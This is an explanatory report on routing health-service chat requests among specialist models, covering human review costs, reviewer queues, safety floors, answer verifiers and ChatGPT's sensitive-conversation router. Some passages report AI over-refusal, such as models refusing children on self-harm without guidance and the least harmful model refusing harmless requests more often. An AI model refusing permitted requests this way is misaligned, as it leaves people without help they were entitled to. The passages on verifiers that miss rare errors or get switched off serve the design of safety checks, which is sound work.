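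MASAI is good evidence that an AI can decide how much human attention a case gets. But at least one radiologist read every scan, while most requests to the health service would never reach a person. PRAIM's radiologists also read the scans tagged as normal, and they found 20 cancers among those in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving those scans unread would have cut the reading by 56.7% and still left detection 16.7% higher than without AI, but they didn't test this on patients.

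The safety net would be easy to adapt. A reviewer at the health service could first decide on a request without seeing the router's scores. If the reviewer ruled out a crisis that a separate detector rated as likely, the software would show the detector's evidence and ask for a second look.

### What to show the reviewer

The information shown with a case can change how accurately people review it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images on which an AI had deferred, 20 in each of four conditions: told that the AI had deferred, told what it had predicted, told both, or told neither. People were right 58.4% of the time when told neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people took the deferral message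 as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more.

Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy on average. When they saw only a prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a right one raised it by 5.1. If those effects stayed constant, showing the prediction would help overall only if the AI were right on more than 63% of the deferred images. It was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so showing the prediction would probably have lowered accuracy slightly even without the experiment's balanced sample.

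People and the AI also tended to fail on the same images. When people saw no prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Similarly, in the health service, wording that causes the router to miss a teenager's distress may cause a reviewer to miss it too.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other datasets or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when told that the AI had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly. Bad advice can still mislead experts. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

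The health service should therefore tell reviewers that the router couldn't match a request to a specialist, but not which specialist it ranked highest. Reviewers still need the full conversation and any verified facts about the account, because without them they would have no more information than the router had.

### People working with language models

More recent studies involve written cases, which are closer to the health service's requests. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed cases with help from a language model that gave either the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that both arrangements did better than conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. In an earlier randomised trial it covers, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions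 about patient care but made them take longer.

Adding a person to an accurate model doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The most accurate approach was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and people decide the rest, which depended on the AI being well calibrated. The study also had AIs debate each other to help people judge. This reduced excessive trust but made people reject more correct answers, so overall accuracy didn't improve.

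*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also reports both errors. With a reasoning model that didn't use tools, the rate of trusting incorrect outputs was 27.4% and the rate of distrusting correct ones was 52.9%. Physicians made fewer such errors with a model that used tools and showed its steps. But showing the reasoning doesn't reliably prevent them. In an experiment described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

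*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared patients' information for specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which suggests the doctors with help weren't copying its assessments. But these doctors also saw the patients themselves. A reviewer with only a short chat to read would have less independent evidence and might rely more on the AI.

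### When review is worth its cost

The earlier cost matrix had no human option. Suppose a review costs 2 units for any request and the reviewer always chooses correctly. If p is the chance that a request is a crisis, the conservative default has an expected cost of 1 + 5p, and the crisis specialist has an expected cost of 4(1 − p).

| Chance of a crisis | Conservative default | Crisis specialist | Human review |
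|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.6 | **2** |
| 30% | 2.5 | 2.8 | **2** |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.6 | **2** |

Review has a lower expected loss than the default when 2 < 1 + 5p, which means p is above 20%. It has a lower expected loss than the crisis specialist when 2 < 4(1 − p), which means p is below 50%. People should therefore review requests with p between 20% and 50%. The default should answer those with p between about 1% and 20%, and the crisis specialist should answer those with p above 50%.

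Review saves the most, 0.67, at p = 1/3, where both automatic options cost 2.67, so it is never the best choice if it costs more than 2.67. At a cost of 2.5, it is best only when p is between 30% and 37.5%.

Reviewers' mistakes also shrink the range in which review is best. Suppose reviewers miss a share e of crises and send those users to the adult specialist, at a cost of 100. The expected cost of review becomes 2 + 100ep, where p is the probability of a crisis. If reviewers miss 1% of crises, review is best only when p is between 25% and 40%. If they miss 2%, review is never the best option.

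To be 90% confident that reviewers miss fewer than 2% of crises, the operator would have to test them on 114 crisis messages without a single miss. Mistakes would do less harm if reviewers sent a request to the adult specialist only after ruling out a crisis, and otherwise chose the default or the crisis specialist. A missed crisis would then usually cause 6 units of harm instead of 100.

### Three hundred requests a day

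If the router defers 300 requests a day and each takes six minutes to review, reviewing them takes 30 hours a day, or six hours each for five people. The workload is much smaller when cases are quick to review. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would defer about 1,000 wildlife photographs a month, which one person could check in no more than three hours.

An operator can also check whether 300 is a plausible number. If every deferred request has at least a 20% chance of being a crisis, at least 60 of the 300 should be crises. A service with 10,000 requests a day and a crisis rate of 0.5% has only 50 crises a day. If that service defers 300 requests a day, its router is overestimating the risk or deferring requests that the default should answer.

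Waits can be long even when there are enough staff for the daily total. Suppose two reviewers are on duty around the clock, which provides 48 hours of staff time for 30 hours of work. If half the requests arrive during six hours in the evening, 25 come in each hour and the reviewers clear 20. After six hours, 30 people are waiting, and someone who joins the queue then will wait 90 minutes, which is longer than a teenager who has taken an overdose can safely wait.

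The service could put urgent requests first, so that the most urgent one reaches a reviewer within six minutes. But the only measure of urgency is the router's estimate, and the router deferred these requests because it wasn't sure. A real crisis that it rated at 20% would wait behind every request rated higher. A third reviewer in the evening would prevent the backlog, since three can clear 30 requests an hour.

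Users in the queue should get a reply while they wait for a person. The conservative default can immediately give them emergency contacts and ask whether anyone has taken too much. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature also responds before a person has reviewed the case. Users can nominate an adult whom ChatGPT may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT first tells the user about the possible alert and encourages them to contact that person themselves. A small trained team then reviews the conversation before any alert goes out. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, IT Brief New Zealand reports, but that would be far too long for a user to wait for a first reply.

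The router can also defer less often when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much less, using a model in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a review carries a penalty of 0.25, and each waiting question adds 0.03 per round. If experts could review everything at once, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. When experts clear a question in only 35% of rounds, that threshold is at most about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. In the health service, a backlog that raised the penalty for a review from 2 to 2.67 would leave no requests worth sending to a person.

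Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If a few early answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop deferring similar ones even if most are wrong, and it would then get no reviews to correct the mistake. Their method therefore assumes that accuracy is low until enough reviews show otherwise.

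This matters most when a model's confidence is misleading. When one small model gave the same answer to a medical exam question 20 times out of 20, that answer was right only 68% of the time. Treating such agreement as accuracy led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the paper's method. The experts in these experiments were simulated and always right, so the results don't include the effect of tired reviewers.

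Overloaded reviewers may keep up only by reading less. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, warns that review can become a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently. An operator who sees average review times fall from six minutes to two should find out whether reviewers are getting faster or have stopped reading the earlier messages.

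### When there is no settled right answer

A biopsy or later follow-up can usually show whether a radiologist was right about a scan, but reviewers who disagree about whether a sixteen-year-old should get a particular answer may never find out who was right, even if they learn what happened to the teenager. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) notes that there is no unified set of categories for mental health crises. Before evaluating language models, the study had to define six categories and have experts design a protocol for judging responses.

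People may also struggle with the same requests as the router. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked 1,854 US adults and six reasoning models which post in a pair of social media posts was more likely to break a content policy. Difficulty affected people and models in similar ways. Both were applying a written policy, which is easier than deciding what the policy should be.

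Disagreement among reviewers also undermines the rule for deferring, because the rule depends on how often the person is right. Suppose 60% of reviewers would send a request to the crisis specialist and 40% to the teen specialist, and the operator treats one randomly chosen reviewer's decision as the right answer. A router that always picks the majority view matches that answer 60% of the time, while a second randomly chosen reviewer matches it 0.6² + 0.4², or 52% of the time. Under the rule, the router therefore keeps the request, even though the reviewers' disagreement may be a good reason for people to discuss it.

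The same is true of any split. If the reviewers who set the right answers and the reviewers who handle deferred requests have similar views and see the same text, a router that has learned the majority view will never do worse on average than one of those reviewers. A reviewer can do better only by knowing or finding out something the router doesn't know. The reviewer might check a licence, recognise local slang or ask the teenager a question and judge the reply. If the operator gives reviewers only the router's input and a list of specialists, deferring to them mostly adds delay.

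When a request involves disputed norms, a second reviewer can show whether the first decision was typical. Sending 10% of the 300 daily requests to two people would add three hours of work a day. If the two disagree, the user should get the more cautious answer for now, and the people responsible for the norms should decide how to handle similar requests in future, so that the answer a teenager gets doesn't depend on who is on duty.

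## Limiting harm when nobody notices the error

Clarifying questions, the conservative default and human reviewers help only when the router's confidence is low, and it was highly confident in its routing of the distressed sixteen-year-old's question. The operator therefore needs protections that work even when the router makes a high-confidence error. The table lists seven, in the order they apply to a request.

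| Protection | Example in the health service | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common floor | Every specialist asks whether anyone has taken too much before it gives a toxic dose | An extra step for users who don't need it |
| Handing back | The adult specialist returns a question about a cat | Delay, and cautious answers to some ordinary users |
| Restricted tools and data | Only accounts with a verified licence can open the dosing database | Professionals lose access if verification fails |
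| Check on the answer | A second model tests the clinician specialist's draft against crisis norms | An extra model call, and no text on screen until it finishes |
| Routing again | The router rereads the conversation at every message | More computation, and changes of tone partway through |
| Label | The answer carries the words "Written for clinicians" | Users learn how to steer the router |
| Later correction | A follow-up message withdraws the answer and gives emergency contacts | Reviewers' time, and needless alarm if the correction is wrong |

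Experiments directly support only two of these measures, checking answers and rereading the conversation, and those experiments didn't involve specialists with different norms. The case for the other five rests on reasoning and on what companies have deployed.

### Halving the harm or halving the frequency

In the earlier cost example, the router sent ten of the 50 crises to the adult specialist, adding 100 units each. It also sent 194 ordinary requests to the crisis specialist, adding 776 units in total.

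| Change | Missed crises | Cost of each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,776 |
| Half as many missed crises | 5 | 100 | 1,276 |
| Half the cost of each | 10 | 50 | 1,276 |
| Both | 5 | 50 | 1,026 |

Halving the number of routing errors reduces total damage as much as halving the average harm per error, because total damage is the product of the two. But one may be much easier to achieve than the other. Extra training barely improved the routers in the plateau study, and catching more crises can also mean more crisis replies to people who don't need them.

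Making each error less harmful also has drawbacks, mostly for the 9,506 ordinary users who correctly reach the adult specialist. A change that prevents 500 units of loss is worthwhile only if each of them loses less than about 0.05 units. If it affects only the 300 who ask about doses, it is worthwhile even if each loses up to 1.67 units, which is more than the 1 unit a user loses from a fully cautious answer. Protections should therefore apply only to subjects where a mistake is dangerous.

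A less harmful error also lets the router hold back less often, so more ordinary users get a full answer.

### What belongs in the common floor

A floor can contain only rules that every specialist's intended users can accept. "Never state a toxic dose" would protect the teenager but deprive the pharmacist of a figure they need. "Ask whether anyone has taken too much before stating a toxic dose" delays the pharmacist by a few seconds and gives the teenager a chance to say what is wrong. The teenager can still answer no, so the service should also require a verified licence before giving the figure.

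Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a way to decide which harms need a fixed rule. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, which they define as

U − λ × (computation + retries + human review + Σₖ pₖLₖ)

Here U is the value of the requests the system completes correctly, λ converts damage into the same units as U, pₖ is the probability of failure k, and Lₖ is the damage it does. The sum excludes severe harms whose damage nobody can credibly estimate. For each of these, the system must meet a cap on its probability, pₖ ≤ εₖ, before its score counts.

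The health service's cost matrix, by contrast, trades missed crises against cautious answers to ordinary users. Under RADE, if a missed crisis counted as severe, convenience could never justify exceeding its cap. The caps also apply to each affected group separately, so good results for adults couldn't make up for bad ones for teenagers. A rule belongs in the floor if it prevents a harm the operator would refuse to trade off. Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator shouldn't choose the caps alone.

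ChatGPT has something close to a shared minimum standard in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley said the goal was for answers to follow the Model Spec whichever model replies. But specialists given the same rules may still behave differently, because tuning a specialist for its own users can weaken a rule it used to follow. The operator therefore has to recheck the specialist against the shared standard after every round of tuning.

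### Handing a request back

A specialist can also recognise that a request is outside its remit and return a signal instead of an answer. The signal includes a short reason, such as "question about an animal" or "the user may have taken an overdose". The router then chooses again, excluding that specialist.

Suppose the adult specialist hands back eight of the ten missed crises, along with 1% of its ordinary requests, and the conservative default answers them all. Each of those eight crises causes 6 units of harm instead of 100, which reduces the total by 752 units. The 95 ordinary requests handed back needlessly add 95 units, for a net reduction of 657. If the specialist handed back only one of the ten crises, the reduction would be 94 units, and the needless handovers would cancel it out.

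Which of these happens depends on whether the specialist notices something the router missed. It may not, because a specialist tuned for clinicians treats a technical question about a toxic dose as a typical request. AbstentionBench also showed that models often answer when a necessary fact is missing. The operator can improve the odds that each specialist notices the error by tuning it to hand back requests meant for the others.

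The number of handovers needs a limit. If the pharmacist who has taken an overdose asks for the toxic threshold, the clinician specialist might pass the request to the crisis specialist, which might classify it as clinical and pass it back. One handover is probably enough for the health service, with the conservative default answering if the second specialist also declines. A handover also shouldn't give an unverified user access to more dangerous information. Otherwise, someone could keep rewording a question until it reached the most permissive specialist.

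### Tools and data

The operator can tie permissions to the user's account instead of to the specialist. A teenager who reaches the clinician specialist by mistake then could not use it to open patient records or issue a prescription. Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar separation for customer support, where an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before it issues the refund.

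According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT can by default use records from new health connections without asking each time, but it still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing someone a training plan based on those records. OpenAI chose this default after more than 70% of its health users had already allowed ChatGPT to use their data without asking.

Restrictions like these limit what a misrouted model can do, but they have less effect on what it can tell the user. The clinician specialist can probably state a toxic dose without querying a database, so the operator has to control the answer as well.

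### Checking the finished answer

Checking a finished answer is easier than routing a request, because the router has to infer who is asking from a few words, while the check only has to look for something in the text, such as a toxic dose. The service can compare the specialist's draft with the norms of the next most likely specialist and withhold the draft if it breaks those norms.

For the teenager's question, the adult specialist was the next most likely, at 11%. Adult norms allow the limit on the packet but not the toxic threshold, so the check would catch the threshold. It wouldn't catch the failure to ask whether the user is safe, because only crisis norms require that, and the crisis specialist ranked last, at 1.5%.

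Likelihood alone is therefore a poor way to choose the second set of norms. Suppose the clinician's answer would do 100 units of harm to someone in crisis and 5 to an ordinary adult. Multiplying these harms by the router's scores gives 1.5 for the crisis specialist and 0.55 for the adult one, so crisis norms should come first. Pharmacists who ask the same question would trigger the same check, so a verified licence should exempt them unless they say they have taken something themselves.

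In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a system that corrects finished answers. One adapter checks the question and answer for six types of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence (including self-harm) and a general category. If it finds one, a second adapter tuned for that type rewrites the answer. Otherwise, the system sends the original answer unchanged.

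Because the adapters run on the same model that wrote the answer and reuse its stored computation, the wait for the first word stayed constant as a conversation got longer, whereas it increased with ordinary adapters. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work with a closed model available only through an API.

On three safety datasets, the first adapter identified the type of harm with an F1 score above 80%, even on a 2-billion-parameter model. An untuned Gemma model six times that size did about as well on two of the datasets. The correct labels came from another automatic classifier, so the score measures agreement with that classifier, not with people. The answers to be corrected came from the unsafe side of each dataset, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the system would rewrite a harmless answer.

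For the rewriting step, two judge models compared each original answer with its correction. The tuned correctors did well, but the same Granite models did about as well without tuning. An operator could therefore start by prompting an existing model to correct answers, and train one only if prompting doesn't work well enough.

The system corrects only one harm per answer, but the clinician specialist's reply to the teenager has two faults, giving the dose and not asking about safety. The six types of harm would also affect almost any reader, whereas an accurate dose is dangerous only to some. The study shows that a small model can sort and repair bad answers, but it doesn't show that the model can tell when a good answer has reached the wrong person.

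Abbas and colleagues propose letting a system escalate a case to a stronger model or a person after it has written an answer, for instance when a search fails, the evidence conflicts or a verifier is uncertain. A case that looked easy at first could still be escalated. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. All three triggers could miss the teenager's answer because it is accurate and well sourced, so a health service's verifier has to check for norms as well as facts.

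They also warn that a verifier with a good overall score can miss the rare errors that matter most, and that an overloaded system may switch its verifier off. The health service should give the conservative default's answer if the verifier can't run.

### Routing again at every message

A wrong route does less harm if it lasts for only one answer. Suppose the router misses 20% of crises at each message. If the misses were independent, only 0.8% of crises would still be missed after three messages. But someone whose wording hides their distress once may write the same way again. If half of the missed users write in a way the router never detects, about 10% of crises stay missed however many messages follow.

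A router that picks a specialist anew for each message can also undo a correct decision if it reads only the latest message, so it needs to keep track of earlier signs of distress.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting later requests. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry relevant context from one conversation to another. A separate model writes them for rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

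OpenAI tested both changes on difficult simulated conversations in which the risk became clear gradually.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe responses within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also covered the answering model, not a router. They are still good evidence that earlier context helps. The health service could give the same notes to its router and to every specialist.

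The notes can also cause errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note that someone had mentioned suicide could send their ordinary questions to the crisis specialist for as long as the service kept the note. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the notes, but this overall result could hide a bad experience for a few people with false notes. A health service should let verified clinicians challenge a route and needs to treat the notes as sensitive medical information.

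### Labels and later corrections

A label helps mainly when the router picks a specialist that is too strict. A pharmacist who sees "Written for users aged 13 to 17" knows why the answer is vague and can ask for another specialist, but a teenager who sees "Written for clinicians" already has the figure they wanted and has little reason to complain. Anthropic labels answers when Claude switches models, but naming the model wouldn't be enough in the health service, because few users would know which norms it follows.

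A slower, more thorough detector can look for permissive errors after the answer has gone out. If it finds one, the service can replace the answer in the chat history and send a message giving emergency contacts and asking whether the user is safe. The mammography safety net prompted a second look before the radiologist's decision was final, but here the teenager has already read the dose and may have closed the app. The service should therefore also send the message as a notification if the user has allowed notifications.

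Contacting someone else is a more drastic option. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert when automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The alert contains only what parents need to protect the teenager. It can bring help to someone who has stopped replying, but a mistaken alert could damage a teenager's trust in the service and their parents.

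### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI has tried to improve both its routing and the model that answers when a request isn't specially routed. In early September 2025, it announced that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models. It said that in its tests these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted prompts designed to make them break the rules.

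Users soon noticed the switches. By the end of the month, the system was switching models for "sensitive or emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the acute distress described in the announcement. ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that people couldn't turn the switching off, and quoted one user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Many complaints came from paying subscribers who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o.

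On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to recognise distress better. According to OpenAI's release notes, the model now handled conversations involving distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning. People in distress would get a quicker reply, and those already using GPT-5 Instant no longer needed to switch models.

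On 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, adds that this also removed the routing for distress. OpenAI justified the removal by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks.

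Safety wasn't OpenAI's only consideration in dropping the router. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive, and a source told WIRED that the long waits had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI cited user feedback and choice as its reasons. The rollback therefore shows that the company considered the new default safe enough, but not that it would have dropped the router for safety reasons alone.

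Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching to reasoning models until 14 September 2026. When OpenAI retired it, the company said ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". In the announcement, OpenAI didn't name the triggers or the model that takes over. The announcement covers only those two plans, so it doesn't show whether free users have regained the routing for distress.

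Their default model is also unclear. The release notes list it as GPT-6 Luna from October 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from later that month, lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Better routing or a smaller gap

The extra damage from missing sensitive conversations is

p × m × (c_default − c_special)

where p is the share of requests that are sensitive, m is the share of those the router misses, and the two costs are the average harm when the default model or the special one answers. Better routing reduces m, and a better default model reduces the gap in the brackets. If GPT-5 Instant really matched the reasoning model by October 2025, the gap was close to zero and even a perfect router would have added almost nothing. The gap could still be large for people who had chosen GPT-4o, until OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

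A smaller gap also helps with errors nobody notices, and it avoids the unannounced switches that angered subscribers. But everyone then depends on one model, so an update that weakens its response to distress affects every user at once. OpenAI's claim that the two models performed equally well rests on its own tests, and the release notes give no figures.

ChatGPT could close the gap because both models were supposed to give a distressed adult the same kind of help. The health service can't make its clinician and teen specialists identical without defeating the purpose of having both, but it can close the gap where there is no reason for their norms to differ. All four specialists could notice a possible overdose, ask whether anyone has taken too much and give emergency contacts, while only the clinician specialist explains toxic doses.

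If that reduced the damage from each missed crisis from 100 units to 10, the ten missed crises would cause 100 units of damage instead of 1,000. To do the same through routing alone, the router would have to miss only one in 50 crises instead of ten in 50. The conservative default would then be best only when the chance of a crisis was between 20% and 33%, so far fewer ordinary users would get a cautious answer.

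## Testing the whole system before and after release

An operator could avoid most of the difficulties of routing by sending every request to one good model. Before releasing a routed service, it should therefore check that the service does less harm than the best single model would. The check is fair only if the operator chooses that model without seeing the test results.

### The honest baseline

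If a team runs 44 models on a few dozen test requests, some will do better than usual by luck, so the top scorer will probably do worse on the next batch. The top scorer is also an unfair baseline for the team's router, because nobody could have known to pick it before the test. The fair baseline is the model that did best on the training data, which an operator could have deployed.

In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) prove that picking the best single model on the test questions makes the possible gain from routing look smaller, on average, than it is. They also measured the gain with eight small models on four benchmarks. A router that always chose a model with the right answer, whenever there was one, would have answered 9.7 to 30.7 more questions per hundred correctly than the best single model. The best practical router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4%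 of that gain. After allowing for the number of options they compared, the researchers couldn't rule out that none of the routers beat the best single model.

### What *False Floors* found

That study measured correct answers, whereas Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured harm in *False Floors*, using published results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automatic judges did. For each model, a simple classifier used the request to estimate the chance of a harmful answer, and the router favoured the model with the lowest estimate.

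With a random split of the data, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.86, but this fell to only 0.65 when the test requests came from categories absent from the training data. AUROC is the chance that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, and pure guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer when the categories were new. The smaller pools are random draws from the 44 models.

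| Models to choose from | Best model picked with hindsight | Honest baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router does worse than the hindsight baseline in every row. With 44 models, it couldn't have done better, because in each group of test requests at least one model gave no harmful answers. The router beats the honest baseline by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points on average, but the median difference is zero.

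The median is zero because the router usually ended up using one model for everything. It scored model i on request x as

sᵢ(x) = λ × pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ) × p̄ᵢ

where pᵢ(x) is the estimated chance of harm on that request, p̄ᵢ is the model's average estimate, and λ is a weight tuned on the training data. Tuning for new categories almost always set λ to zero, which makes the router ignore the request and choose the model with the lowest average. The tuned router used more than one model in only 0.5% of two-model pools and in none of the larger ones. Nearly all its advantage over the honest baseline came from choosing a better fixed model.

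With random splits, the router did switch between models, and it beat even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points. So routing can improve results when future requests resemble the ones used for tuning.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. With only one of the two judges, the router's 3.1-point advantage in the full pool disappeared. Choosing the baseline with hindsight also made much less difference on the other safety datasets.

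A low harm rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model and ranked 37th at avoiding such refusals. An operator that chose its baseline by harm alone could end up comparing its router with a model that many users would find useless.

### An experiment with different norms

The models in Bhatti and Vaddina's *False Floors* weren't tuned for different groups of users, so one model could be the best choice for nearly every request. In the health service, no single specialist suits everyone, so routing could improve results more than it did in the paper.

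But the operator could also give one general model all four sets of norms and the same account details that the router sees. To find out whether specialists do better, an experiment should compare five systems on the same requests:

- the specialists with the real router
- the specialists with perfect routing, based on who each user really is
- the general model with every set of norms
- the single specialist that did best on the training data
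- the conservative default for everyone

Graders would score the answers the same way as for the cost matrix. If perfect routing clearly beat the general model but the real router didn't, the specialists would be worth keeping and the router would need work. If even perfect routing didn't beat the general model, the operator could drop the specialists.

### Routers that passed an audit and then failed

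A router can also pass a release test by luck. In the November 2026 audit by Hu and colleagues, nearly a third of the cheapest routers that passed later missed a target. The average miss was 3.15 percentage points, and one in ten misses exceeded 7.4 points. For the strictest targets, a maximum error rate of 30% and a minimum coverage of 60%, more than half failed.

Using separate data for the final check helped less than an operator might expect. Of the routers that were chosen on one sample and passed a check on another, 21% still failed later. The check accepted a router even if it passed by a tiny margin.

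Auditing more data also helped. With a five-point margin, increasing the audit from 10% to 40% of the data cut the share of attempts that ended in a failed deployment from 10.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues' method required both a margin and a statistical bound, and only 0.7% of the routers it deployed failed. It usually rejected the cheapest router that seemed to pass, and the routers it chose cost roughly twice as much to run, though the two methods didn't deploy on exactly the same tasks.

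All these failures occurred on stored benchmark results, with no change in the kind of request between the audit and the final test. In a live service, requests would also cover new subjects and the models would be updated, so the failure rate could be higher.

### Hold out whole categories

The health service's operator should leave entire subjects, such as eating disorders or medicines for babies, out of tuning and use them only for testing. It should repeat this with different subjects, because results can depend heavily on which ones it leaves out. A random split is useful for estimating performance on familiar requests, but the operator should report those results separately.

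Testing should also hold out whole sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that detect malicious prompts. On one model, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style.

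The health service could create the same problem by asking clinicians to write all its crisis messages and taking all its ordinary ones from logs. The router might then learn to recognise how clinicians write. Each source should supply both kinds of message.

### Change only who is asking

Paired requests show whether a router responds to the person or only to the topic. Each pair has the same wording but different senders, such as the paracetamol question from a verified pharmacist and from a sixteen-year-old. The DSC benchmark instead varied the difficulty of requests within a category.

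*CompAIssionate Other* (2026) used a similar design to study how models respond to distress. The researchers took posts from people in distress and added a sentence such as "I'm disabled" or "I'm an immigrant", leaving the rest unchanged. Each post appeared under 16 conditions, including one with no added sentence and two with the neutral identities "student" and "teacher". The neutral identities matter because any added sentence might change the reply. The health service could likewise check that its router ignores "I'm left-handed" but not "I'm fifteen".

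The operator should run separate tests with the deciding fact in the account record, in an earlier message, and in the request itself. A router that reads only the latest message would pass only the test with the fact in the request.

The pairs should include requests with no alarming words. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager. Some requests had obvious warning signs, such as mentions of e-cigarettes or sex, while others asked for ordinary film and television recommendations. The models gave unsuitable answers to the ordinary requests 14.7 to 80 percentage points more often. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the requests with warning signs, but 80% of its answers to the ordinary requests were unsuitable, often because they included adult-rated titles.

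The researchers then changed a single word, for example from "engaging" to "explicit". In five of the six models, this reduced unsuitable answers, mainly because the models refused more often, but in Gemini 3 Flash it increased them by almost 60 points. Asking for an "explicit" film changes the meaning of the request as well as its wording. The test was also small, with 118 original requests, and involved no router. Still, a health service that tests only messages containing words like "overdose" could miss similar failures.

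Two router versions are easier to compare when the operator runs both on the same pairs. The operator can ignore pairs that both versions get right or both get wrong, and use McNemar's test on the rest. Suppose the new version fixes 18 pairs and breaks 6. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably better. The operator should still read the six broken pairs, since one might involve a crisis.

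### Force the wrong route

To measure the harm done by rare errors, the operator should repeat the forced-misrouting procedure used to build the cost matrix, both before release and after retuning any specialist.

Running the test with and without the common floor also shows how much the floor helps. Suppose the clinician specialist, given 100 questions from distressed teenagers, states a toxic dose 60 times without the floor and 5 times with it. The floor has prevented most of those answers, and the remaining five show where it needs work.

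### Count permissive and strict errors separately

Strict errors need a separate count because a refusal can look safe. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how language models respond to children, including those aged 7 to 11. In 83.8% of the responses about self-harm, the model refused without giving adequate guidance. A test for dangerous content alone would have passed those responses, even though they gave the child little help.

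Over-refusals also need to be counted separately, because a specialist can refuse a correctly routed request. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses might get no answer because the router chose the teen specialist, or because the clinician specialist refused to discuss the subject. Retraining the router would fix only the first problem.

The operator should have at least two judges grade a sample of the answers and have people settle disagreements. Bhatti and Vaddina found that their two automatic judges agreed on 82.8% of answers, and that switching judges changed which model looked safest.

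### Test the parts together

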